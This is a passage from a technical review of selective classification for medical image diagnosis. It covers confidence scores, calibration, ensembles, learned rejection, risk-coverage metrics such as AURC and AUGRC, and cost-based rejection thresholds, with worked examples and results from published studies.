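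This score is poorly suited to ambiguous images. An image of a scar from healed tuberculosis may lie close to many training images, some with active disease and some without. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested several scores computed from a network's intermediate layers, along with other advanced methods, on a wide range of medical datasets. None consistently beat the highest class probability at detecting misclassified images.

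Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *DEGRE* with two other scores designed for unfamiliar images, ODIN and the energy score. On a set of head CT images, with a five-network ensemble, ODIN had an AURC of 0.105 and the energy score 0.217, both worse than the 0.033 for the highest probability. The scores also rejected different images on COVID-19 chest X-rays. The team classed 35 of the 40 images rejected by the highest probability as ambiguous and none as unfamiliar, while ODIN rejected 14 unfamiliar images and no ambiguous ones. A distance score therefore works better as a separate filter with its own threshold than as a replacement for the highest probability.

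### Calibration and ranking

To estimate ECE, the developer sorts the test images into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of them, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 images, with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right (0.90). The other bin holds the remaining 40, with an average confidence of 0.70, and 30 are right (0.75). Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.05.

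A badly calibrated classifier can still rank every correct answer above every wrong one. If it gave a confidence of 0.60 to every correct answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.57 would reject all of its errors and nothing else.

Temperature scaling puts its one adjustable number, T, inside the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that maximizes the average log probability of the true classes in the calibration set. A T above 1 brings the predicted probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them further apart.

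With two classes, the highest probability depends only on the gap d between the two raw scores:

highest probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

This increases with d for any T, so scaling changes the right threshold but not the ranking.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with raw scores of 4, 3 and −4 has a highest probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. For an image with scores of 4, 2.2 and 2.2, the highest probability falls from 0.75 to 0.55, so it ranks above the first image at T = 1 but below it at T = 2. The effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on everyday photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of each network but left the excess AURC, the part due to imperfect ranking,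 largely unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the excess AURC the most.

They also warn against histogram binning, a correction that gives every image in a bin the same confidence, because the choice among tied images is then effectively random. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, can cause ties too. When Nguyen Hong and colleagues applied it to a five-network ensemble for intracranial haemorrhage, the AURC stayed at 0.0221 but the share of rejected images rose from 4.6% to 61.4%. Ties are a likely reason, since a small change in the threshold can reject a large block of tied images at once.

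In an ensemble, the answer can also depend on whether the developer applies the temperature before or after averaging the networks' probabilities. Suppose one network gives cancer a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.30. The average is 0.60, so the answer is cancer. If calibration gives T = 2 for the first network and T = 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.16, and the average falls to 0.45, so the answer changes to no cancer. Even one temperature shared by all the networks can change the answer if the developer applies it before averaging, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out.

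Scaling each network separately also tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found that averaging well-calibrated networks produced confidence below the actual accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, address this by averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the averaged prediction. This keeps the ensemble's answers and, with two classes, its ranking of images by confidence.

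### Two networks on Pap smears

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, measured ranking and calibration in the same experiment. They fine-tuned two small networks pretrained on ImageNet, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, on the Herlev dataset, which has 917 images of single cervical cells (675 abnormal and 242 normal).

Each fifth of the images served as the test set in one of five rounds. In each round, the networks trained on 85% of the remaining images, and the other 15%, about 110 images, were used to fit a temperature to each network. The ensemble averaged the two networks' scaled probabilities, and the confidence score was the highest class probability. The table compares the ensemble with Swin-Tiny, the better of the two networks.

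| | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble of both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| AURC (average of five folds) | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| ECE | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 of 675 | 14 of 675 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 of 242 | 11 of 242 |

The ensemble ranked its answers better, but its confidence values were less accurate and it missed more abnormal cells. These results are compatible because each row measures something different.

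AURC depends on how the images are ranked by confidence. If Swin-Tiny gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and TinyViT gives it 0.40, the average is about 0.70 and the mistake drops down the ranking. A correct answer that both networks give 0.97 stays near the top. The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds. A statistical test gave p = 0.028, but Albzour and Lam advise treating this cautiously because the folds overlap in their training images.

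The same change in order also affects coverage before the first error, but this measure is fragile because a single image can determine it. The ensemble's 668 most confident answers were all correct, while Swin-Tiny made its first mistake after 168, however accurate its next answers were. If the ensemble had ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it would have reached 97.3% coverage without an error. The 668-answer cutoff was also found by looking back at the test results, so the absence of errors above it does not guarantee any error rate on new images.

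ECE got worse because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle. Both networks were already underconfident, with fitted temperatures of 0.655 and 0.587. A likely cause is label smoothing, which set the training target for the correct class at 0.95 when the networks were right on more than 96% of images. Temperature scaling corrected much of the underconfidence, for example by raising a Swin-Tiny probability of 0.90 to 0.97. Averaging the scaled probabilities then probably brought some of it back, as Wu and Gales would predict. Fitting another temperature after averaging might have lowered the ECE without changing the ranking within any fold, but Albzour and Lam did not report trying it.

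The ensemble made fewer errors in total (25 against 31), but it classed more abnormal cells as normal, which is the more serious mistake in screening. AURC counts both kinds of error equally. The difference of four missed cells is too small to rule out chance. All 14 missed cells were among the 249 images with the lowest confidence, so at 72.8% coverage they would have gone to a cytologist.

These figures are limited evidence about screening, because nearly three-quarters of the cells are abnormal, whereas most screening samples are normal, and each image shows one cell instead of a whole slide. Albzour and Lam balanced the folds by class but do not mention grouping cells by patient, so cells from one woman may be in both training and test sets. Their other 2026 study, on liquid-based samples, found no consistent reliability benefit from ensembles once the single networks were calibrated.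 It did not measure ranking, so the two findings can both be true.

### Learning when to abstain

A developer can also train the rejection rule. SelectiveNet does this with one shared network that has three output branches. The prediction branch f gives the class, the selection branch g gives a number between 0 and 1 for accepting the image, and an auxiliary branch h predicts the class for every image. Training minimizes

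L = α [selective error + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²] + (1 − α) · error of h

The selective error is the average training loss of f, weighted by g, so mistakes on images with a low g add little to it. The penalty applies whenever coverage falls below the target c, because otherwise g could accept only a few easy images. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's settings of λ = 32 and α = 0.5, coverage of 70% against a target of 80% adds 0.5 × 32 × 0.1², or 0.16, to the loss. The auxiliary branch, which gets the other half of the weight, makes the shared layers learn from every image. Without it, the network would focus on a subset of images before learning useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong ones.

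Geifman and El-Yaniv compare training for a target coverage to studying for an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten, so a student who knows this in advance can prepare just five topics. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's selective error was 0.86%, against 1.05% for an ordinary network that used its highest class probability as the confidence score. SelectiveNet needs a separate training run for each target coverage. Its actual coverage can also miss the target (a network trained for 70% answered 77% of the test images), so the developer still has to set a threshold on held-out images, which need no labels.

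Researchers disagree about the source of the gain. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) argue that methods of this kind do well because their training produces a classifier that generalizes better, not because of the rejection rule they learn. They propose keeping the trained network but rejecting images whose highest class probability is low.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, came to a similar conclusion about language models that answer factual questions. Their formula separates the two sources of improvement. If r₀ is the original error rate and c the coverage, then

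selective error = r₀ / c − A − D · (1 − c) / c

A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of rejected questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and rejects 20, including 8 of the mistakes. Without retraining, A is 0 and D is 8/20 = 0.4, so the selective error is 10/80 − 8/80 = 2/80, or 2.5%. Averaged over nine tests, D was 84.3% for a model trained to abstain and 84.6% for the original model with a strong confidence score. The trained model's remaining advantage came from A.

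The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues supports the sceptics. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods at one or more coverage levels, and it rejected the rarer class disproportionately. On seven datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of cases, its share of the answered cases at 70% coverage was 38% of its share of all cases. Most other methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. If the rare class is the disease, the model refers many of the sick patients to a clinician, which may be welcome, but its low selective error comes mostly from answering for healthy people.

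Nguyen Hong and colleagues report much larger gains for DEGRE. It leaves the trained networks unchanged, so it is less open to the objection that it only improves the classifier. DEGRE trains a small network on held-out images to predict whether the ensemble is wrong, using the ensemble's highest average probability and a measure of "disagreement". Across 12 medical datasets of MRI, X-ray and CT images, the average AURC was 68.2% below that of a standard ensemble.

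There are reasons to doubt that figure. The disagreement measure is the entropy of the average prediction, which depends only on the highest probability when there are two classes. In that case, the small network receives the same information twice, and it can change the ranking only by rejecting some images before others that the model is less confident about. Some of the largest gains are on two haemorrhage datasets, which probably have only two classes.

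Some test sets are also tiny. The percentages for the head CT set are consistent with 30 images, three of which the five-network ensemble misclassified, so moving one or two images in the ranking changes the AURC a lot.

Finally, some results are hard to reconcile. On the intracranial haemorrhage set, the five-network version of DEGRE rejected 24 of what appear to be 324 images and was right on 95.4% of the rest, which leaves about 14 errors. The lowest possible AURC would then be about 0.0044, with those 14 errors just above the threshold and every rejected answer correct. The reported value is 0.0043, even though a useful rejection rule would have caught some errors, which would raise the AURC. Averaging over three runs may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper gives detailed results for six of the 12 datasets, where the reduction ranged from 11% to 81%.

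Some methods with "rejection" in their name do not abstain. *Enhancing Reliability of Medical Image Diagnosis through Top-rank Learning with Rejection Module* (Ji, Bise and Uchida, 2025) trains a network to place as many positive images as possible above the highest-scoring negative one. Its rejection module reduces the influence of unusual negative images during training, and every test image still gets a score. On 1,200 retinal photographs, the share of positive images scored above every negative one rose from 0.481 to 0.499. The variation across the ten folds was about 0.2, so the increase is not evidence of an improvement.

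The case for learned rejection is stronger when the output is a risk estimate. A patient with a 30% chance of lung cancer will probably not develop it, so "no cancer" is likely to be correct, but the doctor still needs to know that the risk is 30%. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (*Calibrated Selective Classification*, 2022) keep the original classifier and train a second network to reject images for which the classifier's probabilities are unreliable. They train this network on deliberately altered images so that it can cope with new conditions. Across image classification and lung cancer tasks, their method cut a summary measure of calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with rejecting by confidence.

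### What to try first

The highest class probability is the best starting point for scoring a diagnostic classifier's confidence. It needs no extra computation and works with any trained network. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in a large study, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, that it was the best method overall across many sources of failure. Fitting a single temperature on the calibration set makes the probabilities easier for clinicians to interpret, but it does not improve rejection when there are two classes.

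The next thing to try is averaging the network's predictions with those of a second network, adapted from a different pretrained one, and fitting the temperature after averaging. This doubles the computation, so it is justified only if it lowers the AURC in most folds without missing more disease. A distance filter and a quality check can be added to either the single network or the ensemble, since neither the highest probability nor an ensemble reliably detects unfamiliar or poor-quality images.

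Before building a learned rejection rule, the developer can train a small model on held-out images to predict the classifier's mistakes, a test based on an idea from Rabanser and Papernot. If the small model predicts mistakes no better than the classifier's highest class probability does, a learned rule would probably help little. The small model needs mistakes to train on, and a classifier as accurate as the Pap smear networks would make only about four on a calibration set of 110 images.

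## Measuring the trade-off between coverage and accuracy

Researchers usually choose between confidence scores by comparing the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This area is simple to calculate, but one badly ranked image can change it by a factor of several, and two classifiers with similar areas can make very different mistakes.

### Drawing the curve

The curve plots the selective error for the top test image ranked by confidence, then the top two, and so on. The table gives these values for ten new invented predictions, two of them wrong, and shows how they change if one of the errors moves from rank 7 to rank 1. Generalized risk is the number of errors among the answered images divided by the number of all images, answered or not.

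| Images answered | Selective error, errors at ranks 7 and 10 | Generalized risk, errors at ranks 7 and 10 | Selective error, errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Generalized risk, errors at ranks 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
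| 8 | 13% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 9 | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 5.8% | 5.0% | 30.3% | 11.0% |

AURC is the average of the selective errors. With errors at ranks 7 and 10, it is

AURC = (1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.058

If both errors were at the bottom of the ranking, AURC would be (1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.031, the lowest value possible for a classifier with two errors in ten. The AURC of this ranking is 0.027 higher, and this difference is the excess AURC. A random ranking would give 0.20 on average, the same as the overall error rate, so this ranking is much closer to the best than to a random one.

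*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that AURC estimates the selective error to expect if someone chose the coverage at random, which no hospital does. A hospital that needs the classifier to answer at least 80% of images gains nothing from a low error rate at 10% coverage, but AURC gives that error rate the same weight as the one at 80%.

Papers also compute the area in slightly different ways. Joining the points with straight lines, instead of averaging them, gives 0.048 for the same ten predictions. Albzour and Lam also divide by the width of the plotted range, which would give 0.053. The differences shrink as the test set grows, but with only a few dozen images they can be as large as the gap between two methods.

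An evaluation also needs a rule for images with tied confidence scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the selective error expected if the tied images were in random order. Ties can come from rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that the softmax function, at the usual 32-bit precision, rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erased the ranking among them. For one accurate network on everyday photographs, repeating the calculation at 64-bit precision cut AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095. A developer who compares a new confidence score with the 32-bit baseline may therefore credit the new score with a gain that comes only from avoiding this rounding.

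### Why one confident error moves AURC so much

Moving one error from rank 7 to rank 1 raises AURC from 0.058 to 0.303, but raises the area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC) only from 0.05 to 0.11. An error at rank 1 makes the selective error 100% when the classifier answers one image, 50% when it answers two, and so on. Generalized risk divides the number of errors among the answered images by all ten images, so the same error adds 10 percentage points at every coverage. Among 1,000 images, an error at rank 1 adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

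Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC unreliable for comparing methods, because a worse system can get a better score. For example, with ten images, a classifier with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 is less accurate than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 (70% against 80%). It also ranks its answers worse. The wrong answer is ranked above the right one in 12 of its 21 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, against 8 of 16 for the other classifier. Its AURC is still better (lower), at 0.259 against 0.303. Its AUGRC is correctly worse, at 0.18 against 0.11.

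AUGRC can't make this mistake, because it depends only on accuracy and on the quality of the ranking:

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy and A is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Improving either always lowers AUGRC. With errors at ranks 7 and 10, a is 0.8 and A is 14/16, so AUGRC is 0.04. This differs from the table's 0.05 because the formula joins the points with straight lines. Subtracting the second term leaves the part due to poor ranking, which is 0.02 here. Excess AURC was supposed to isolate that part, but Traub and colleagues cite two studies in which it still varied with accuracy.

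Selective error is still the right measure for a patient who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Generalized risk applies to a patient whose image the classifier has not yet processed, and it measures the rate of undetected errors across all patients. It needs to be reported with coverage, since a classifier that declines every image has a generalized risk of zero.

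In a test of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Traub and colleagues traced one reversal on small everyday photographs to a few confident errors out of 446, and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. On the only medical dataset, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, AURC and AUGRC ranked all 13 scores identically when the test images came from the same source as the training images. Computing both metrics takes no extra effort, and a disagreement between them is a good reason to look at the most confident errors one by one.

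### A published curve for colorectal slides

Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024), in *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*, trained a classifier to sort slides of colon biopsies and polyps into three classes: no abnormal growth, low-grade lesion and high-grade lesion. It was 93.44% accurate when it classified all 900 test slides. They also reported its accuracy when it declined the 4%, 16% and 50% of slides it was least confident about. The error counts below are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages.

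| Slides refused | Accuracy on the rest | Errors left | Extra slides refused per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.44% | 59 | – |
| 36 (4%) | about 95% | 44 | 2.4 |
| 144 (16%) | 97.27% | 21 | 4.7 |
| 450 (50%) | 99.48% | 2 | 16 |

A pathologist who reads the first 36 refused slides finds an error in roughly two of every five, compared with one in 15 for slides picked at random. Raising the refusal rate from 16% to 50% means reading 306 more slides to avoid about 19 errors, or about 16 slides per error. That is still better than the 36 slides per error expected from picking at random among the remaining slides, but it is hard to justify unless the errors are serious.

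Neto and colleagues say that a classifier that refuses 16% of slides cuts the pathologists' workload by 84%. That is true only if nobody checks the slides it answers, about 21 of which would be wrong. They mainly propose the system as a second opinion, which would save less reading.

Label errors also affect these figures. The classifier disagreed with the label on 81 slides. Pathologists reviewed them without seeing the original diagnosis and sided with the classifier on 22, which raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 93.44%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise the accuracy, because it cannot find slides where the classifier and the label are both wrong. The 22 corrections also show that more than a quarter of apparent errors can be labelling mistakes, and any near the top of the ranking would have inflated AURC.

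### Missed cancers, false alarms and prevalence

The usual curve gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, as in the Pap smear study. In the colorectal test, only about 20 of the 59 errors confused normal tissue with a lesion, and the rest confused low-grade with high-grade lesions. The reported accuracies do not show which kind of error remained after rejection.

Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, separated the errors. They studied 811 patients from Brazil's National Cancer Institute, each with two ultrasound images and a biopsy diagnosis. They set a threshold on separate patients, aiming for 90% coverage, and kept it unchanged for the test.

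| | Cancer | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 175 | 496 | 671 |
| Answered wrongly | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| Refused | 44 | 32 | 76 |
| All | 265 | 546 | 811 |

The classifier's selective error was 8.7%, but among the cases it answered, it called 46 of 221 cancers (21%) benign. It answered only 83.4% of cancers, compared with 94.1% of benign cases. This higher refusal rate for cancers does not help the 46 patients whose cancers it confidently called benign.

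Selective error also depends on prevalence, as it did in the London screening programme. A third of these patients had cancer. If only 1% did, and the classifier behaved the same way on patients with cancer and on those without, its selective error would be 3.7%. It would still miss 21% of the cancers among the cases it answered.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, did this kind of recalculation for a system that suggests either a needle biopsy or no biopsy and sends unclear images to a radiologist. As the assumed share of malignant nodules rose from 5% to 70%, the chance that a "no biopsy" suggestion was right fell from 99.95% to 97.93%, and the chance that a biopsy suggestion was right rose from 29% to 95%. These figures show the effect of prevalence alone, because the recalculation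 kept the system's behavior on malignant and benign nodules fixed. They caution that patients in a low-prevalence clinic may also differ in ways that change that behavior.

A developer can address both problems by drawing separate curves for sensitivity and specificity. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly plots the share of critical cases that the classifier misses among those it answers. It also warns that comparing methods by the area under such a curve can rank them differently from comparing them at a single threshold. A method that does best at 50% to 70% coverage may have the smaller area and still miss more critical cases at 80%, which is closer to the coverage a hospital might use.

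### Error bars

The left end of the curve is estimated from very few images. At 5% coverage of a 1,000-image test set, the selective error is calculated from 50 answers, and a classifier with a true error rate of 6% on those answers would get all 50 right about one time in twenty. Error counts can be small even in the middle of the curve. The colorectal result at 50% coverage is based on about two errors in 450 slides, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for accuracy of 98.4% to 99.9%.

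The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the whole curve or for its area. The developer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and includes all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn. The developer then recomputes the AURC, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing images instead of patients treats two views of the same lesion as independent evidence and usually makes the interval too narrow. Sadib and colleagues had to draw images because the public thyroid dataset they used has no patient identifiers.

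To compare two confidence scores, the developer should compute both on the same draws and look at the difference. Nazarov and colleagues did this with 5,000 draws to test whether disagreement between a patient's two images helps to find errors. AUGRC ranged from 2.0% to 4.8% across their five test groups, so separate intervals for the two scores would have overlapped almost completely. The paired difference was far more precise, at −0.011 percentage points with an interval from −0.056 to 0.033, so disagreement had no clear benefit.

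The bootstrap keeps the trained network fixed, so it does not measure how much the result would change if the network were retrained. It also does not remove the bias of AURC on small test sets. Albzour and Lam mention this bias as a reason for caution, citing *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024).

The rank of a single error can change AURC a lot. On 100 test images, moving one error from rank 50 to rank 1 adds 0.045 to AURC. On 1,000 images, moving one from rank 500 to rank 1 adds 0.007. In the Pap smear study, one extra error at rank 1 in one fold would have more than tripled the ensemble's average AURC.

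### AUC after rejection

Some papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) again for the answered images only. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. After rejection it can fall even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes, as in this invented example with a confidence threshold of 0.70:

| Patients | Number | Disease score | Highest class probability | Outcome |
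|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | answered, right |
| Sick | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | refused |
| Sick | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | answered, wrong |
| Healthy | 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | refused |
| Healthy | 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | answered, right |

Without rejection, the classifier gets 6 of the 22 patients wrong (27%): the two sick patients it misses and the four healthy ones it scores at 0.55. With rejection, it classifies only 14 patients and gets 2 wrong (14%), but the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

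No patient's score has changed. The four sick patients at 0.60 scored higher than every healthy patient, so refusing them removed 48 correctly ordered pairs. The two missed patients now weigh more heavily in the average because they are two of six sick patients instead of two of ten.

AUC can rise for the same reason, when the refused patients happen to be the ones in pairs the classifier ranked in the wrong order. This may explain why AUC rose to 0.91 after rejection in the early chest X-ray study, because the AUCs with and without rejection were measured on different groups of patients. Albzour and Lam cite work by Andrea Pugnana and Salvatore Ruggieri, who found that methods that lower the selective error can fail to raise the AUC of the answered cases. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting AUC once, on all the test images, and reporting sensitivity and specificity after rejection.

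### From ranking errors to counting the ones that remain

For years, many papers judged a confidence score by its "failure AUC", the chance that it gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one (the quantity A in the AUGRC formula). Jaeger and colleagues objected in 2022 that some methods also change the classifier, and therefore which errors there are to detect. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may get a better failure AUC because the added errors are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy as well doesn't solve this, because someone must still decide how to weigh the two numbers.

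They argued that a confidence score is meant to reduce silent failures, which are wrong answers that nobody flags. They therefore proposed AURC, because they thought the measure should count the errors left by the classifier and the confidence score together.

Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet as one example. This method trains an extra network to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Its developers had reported a better failure AUC than Monte Carlo dropout on two sets of everyday photographs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both sets, with 0.0670 against 0.0727 on the harder one.

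*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* applied the same test to medical images in 2023, comparing nine confidence scores on four tasks. Some test images differed from the training images because they had artificial faults such as blur and noise, came from other clinics or laboratory batches, or showed forms of disease missing from the training set. The table gives AURC in percent when the highest class probability is used as the confidence score.

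| Task | Images like the training set | Artificial faults | Other clinics or batches | New forms of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The choice of score affected the results much less than the choice of images. Monte Carlo dropout was the best method overall, but it lowered the AURC for chest X-rays from other sources only from 23.1 to 22.1. On the new forms of skin lesion, all nine scores had an AURC between 45% and 52%, so about half of the answers were wrong on average across coverage levels. A few confident errors could not produce values that high, so the later criticism of AURC does not undo the finding. Some scores also did well on images from one clinic and badly on images from another, so a good result at one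 new site did not guarantee a good result at the next.

Paul Jaeger worked on both of these studies and was one of the researchers who proposed AUGRC in 2024. Both studies had interpreted AURC as a rate of silent failures, but Traub and colleagues concluded that generalized risk measures this rate better. AUGRC still scores the whole system, and ConfidNet still performs worse than dropout on it.

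Later studies have also found simple scores hard to beat. When Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC, no method consistently beat the highest class probability, although dropout improved on it in most settings. In the thyroid study, a score based on the highest probability ranked errors better than the ensemble's disagreement did, on both AURC and AUGRC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compares established scores on photographs with added noise, and reports an excess AURC of 79.0 for the highest probability and 78.8 for the best of four alternatives computed from the same outputs. Another method, ReAct, did much worse, at 490.3. These comparisons are a good reason to distrust a paper that leaves out the highest probability as a baseline.

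### What to report

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) reports a single operating point. The classifier refused 18 of 1,000 images, 12 of which it had got wrong, and the selective error fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. It refused 1.5 images per error avoided, which is a very good rate. But the project had not kept the class probabilities for each image, so Alshamlan could not draw the curve. Based on this one point, the failure AUC could be anywhere from 0.351, which is worse than chance, to 0.996. The records also do not identify the images used to set the thresholds, so the test images may have influenced them.

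A paper on an abstaining classifier should report at least:

- **The full risk-coverage curve**, with the highest class probability as a baseline, an interval from resampling patients, and both AURC and AUGRC. Publishing each image's confidence, prediction and true label lets others recompute all of these.
- **Sensitivity and specificity at each coverage**, with the number of sick and healthy patients the classifier refused. Refused patients need their own row, as no-result cases do in the tables of a clinical study.
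- **Results at a threshold fixed beforehand** on separate patients, including the coverage it actually produced. Nazarov and colleagues aimed for 90% and got between 87.7% and 95.1% in their five test groups.

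## Setting the rejection threshold

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate and coverage at every possible threshold, but a working system needs one threshold. A developer can choose it by weighing the harm of errors against the harm of refusals, by limiting the error rate, or by limiting the number of refused images.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule from 1970 compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of refusing. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection d. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer when

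1 − p < d, or p > 1 − d

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.90, and the classifier should decline any image whose most likely class has a lower probability. With two classes, that probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier should never decline an image if a rejection is more than half as bad as an error.

In medicine the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.5. If q is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

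- answering "normal": 20q
- answering "abnormal": 1 − q
- rejecting: 0.5

Predicting "normal" has a lower expected loss than rejecting when q is below 0.5/20 = 0.025, and predicting "abnormal" has a lower expected loss than rejecting when q is above 0.5. The classifier should reject when q is between 0.025 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "normal" | Cost of "abnormal" | Cost of rejecting | Cheapest choice |
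|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | "normal" |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | "abnormal" |

The classifier should refuse the second patient, whose highest class probability is 0.90, and answer the third, whose highest is only 0.60. A single threshold on the highest class probability cannot do both. Unequal costs call for one threshold per answer, here 0.975 for "normal" and 0.5 for "abnormal".

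The band of rejected probabilities runs from r/20 to 1 − r, where r is the loss assigned to a rejection, so it narrows as r rises. The two ends meet when r/20 = 1 − r, which gives r = 20/21, or about 0.95. The only probability left in the band is then q = 1/21 (0.048), where either answer also has an expected loss of 20/21. If r is any higher, the classifier should never reject, and should answer "normal" below 1/21 and "abnormal" above it. The value of r should include the loss from the clinician's mistakes on rejected images, since the rule otherwise assumes the clinician makes none.

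*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rejection rule for any number of classes and any table of losses. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects the image if that loss is higher than the loss for rejecting.

### Why the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities

The thresholds 0.025 and 0.5 come from the costs alone, so they are right only if q matches the real frequency of disease. Suppose an overconfident network gives q = 0.02 to a group of patients of whom 6% are sick. The rule labels them "normal" at an expected cost of 0.4 per patient, but the real cost is 1.2, more than twice the cost of a rejection. This group can fall on the wrong side of the threshold even if the network ranks its patients perfectly.

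A model can have a low ECE and still be poorly calibrated in the narrow range of probabilities the rule depends on, because ECE averages over all images. Checking that range takes a lot of data. Of 200 images with q near 0.025, about five should show disease if the model is well calibrated, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to nine.

Training can also shift the probabilities in a way that temperature scaling does not fix. Albzour and Lam balanced the classes by showing their networks normal cells more often than they occurred in the data. This tends to raise the predicted probability of "normal". A single temperature can only widen or narrow the gap between the two raw scores, so it cannot shift all the predictions back toward "abnormal".

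A developer who distrusts the probabilities can still use the costs by trying many pairs of thresholds on the calibration set, adding up the cost of the misses, false alarms and rejections for each pair, and keeping the pair with the lowest total. This requires only a good ranking and a calibration set with a realistic share of sick patients. The totals will be unstable if the set contains few sick patients, because each miss adds 20 to the total.

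### Costs, error rate or workload

Many hospitals cannot assign a numerical loss to a missed disease. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that the losses from errors and refusals may not share a unit, as with a delayed cancer diagnosis and ten minutes of a pathologist's time. A hospital can instead fix a maximum selective error and answer as many images as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that both of these approaches, and the one based on losses, lead to the same kind of rule: answer when the expected loss of the best answer is below some cut-off, and reject when it is above. The approaches differ in what the hospital must specify beforehand and which results it leaves uncontrolled.

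| Fixed beforehand | Suits | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of a miss, a false alarm and a rejection | A screening programme or health service that pays for both the reading and the consequences of errors | The error rate and the number of refusals |
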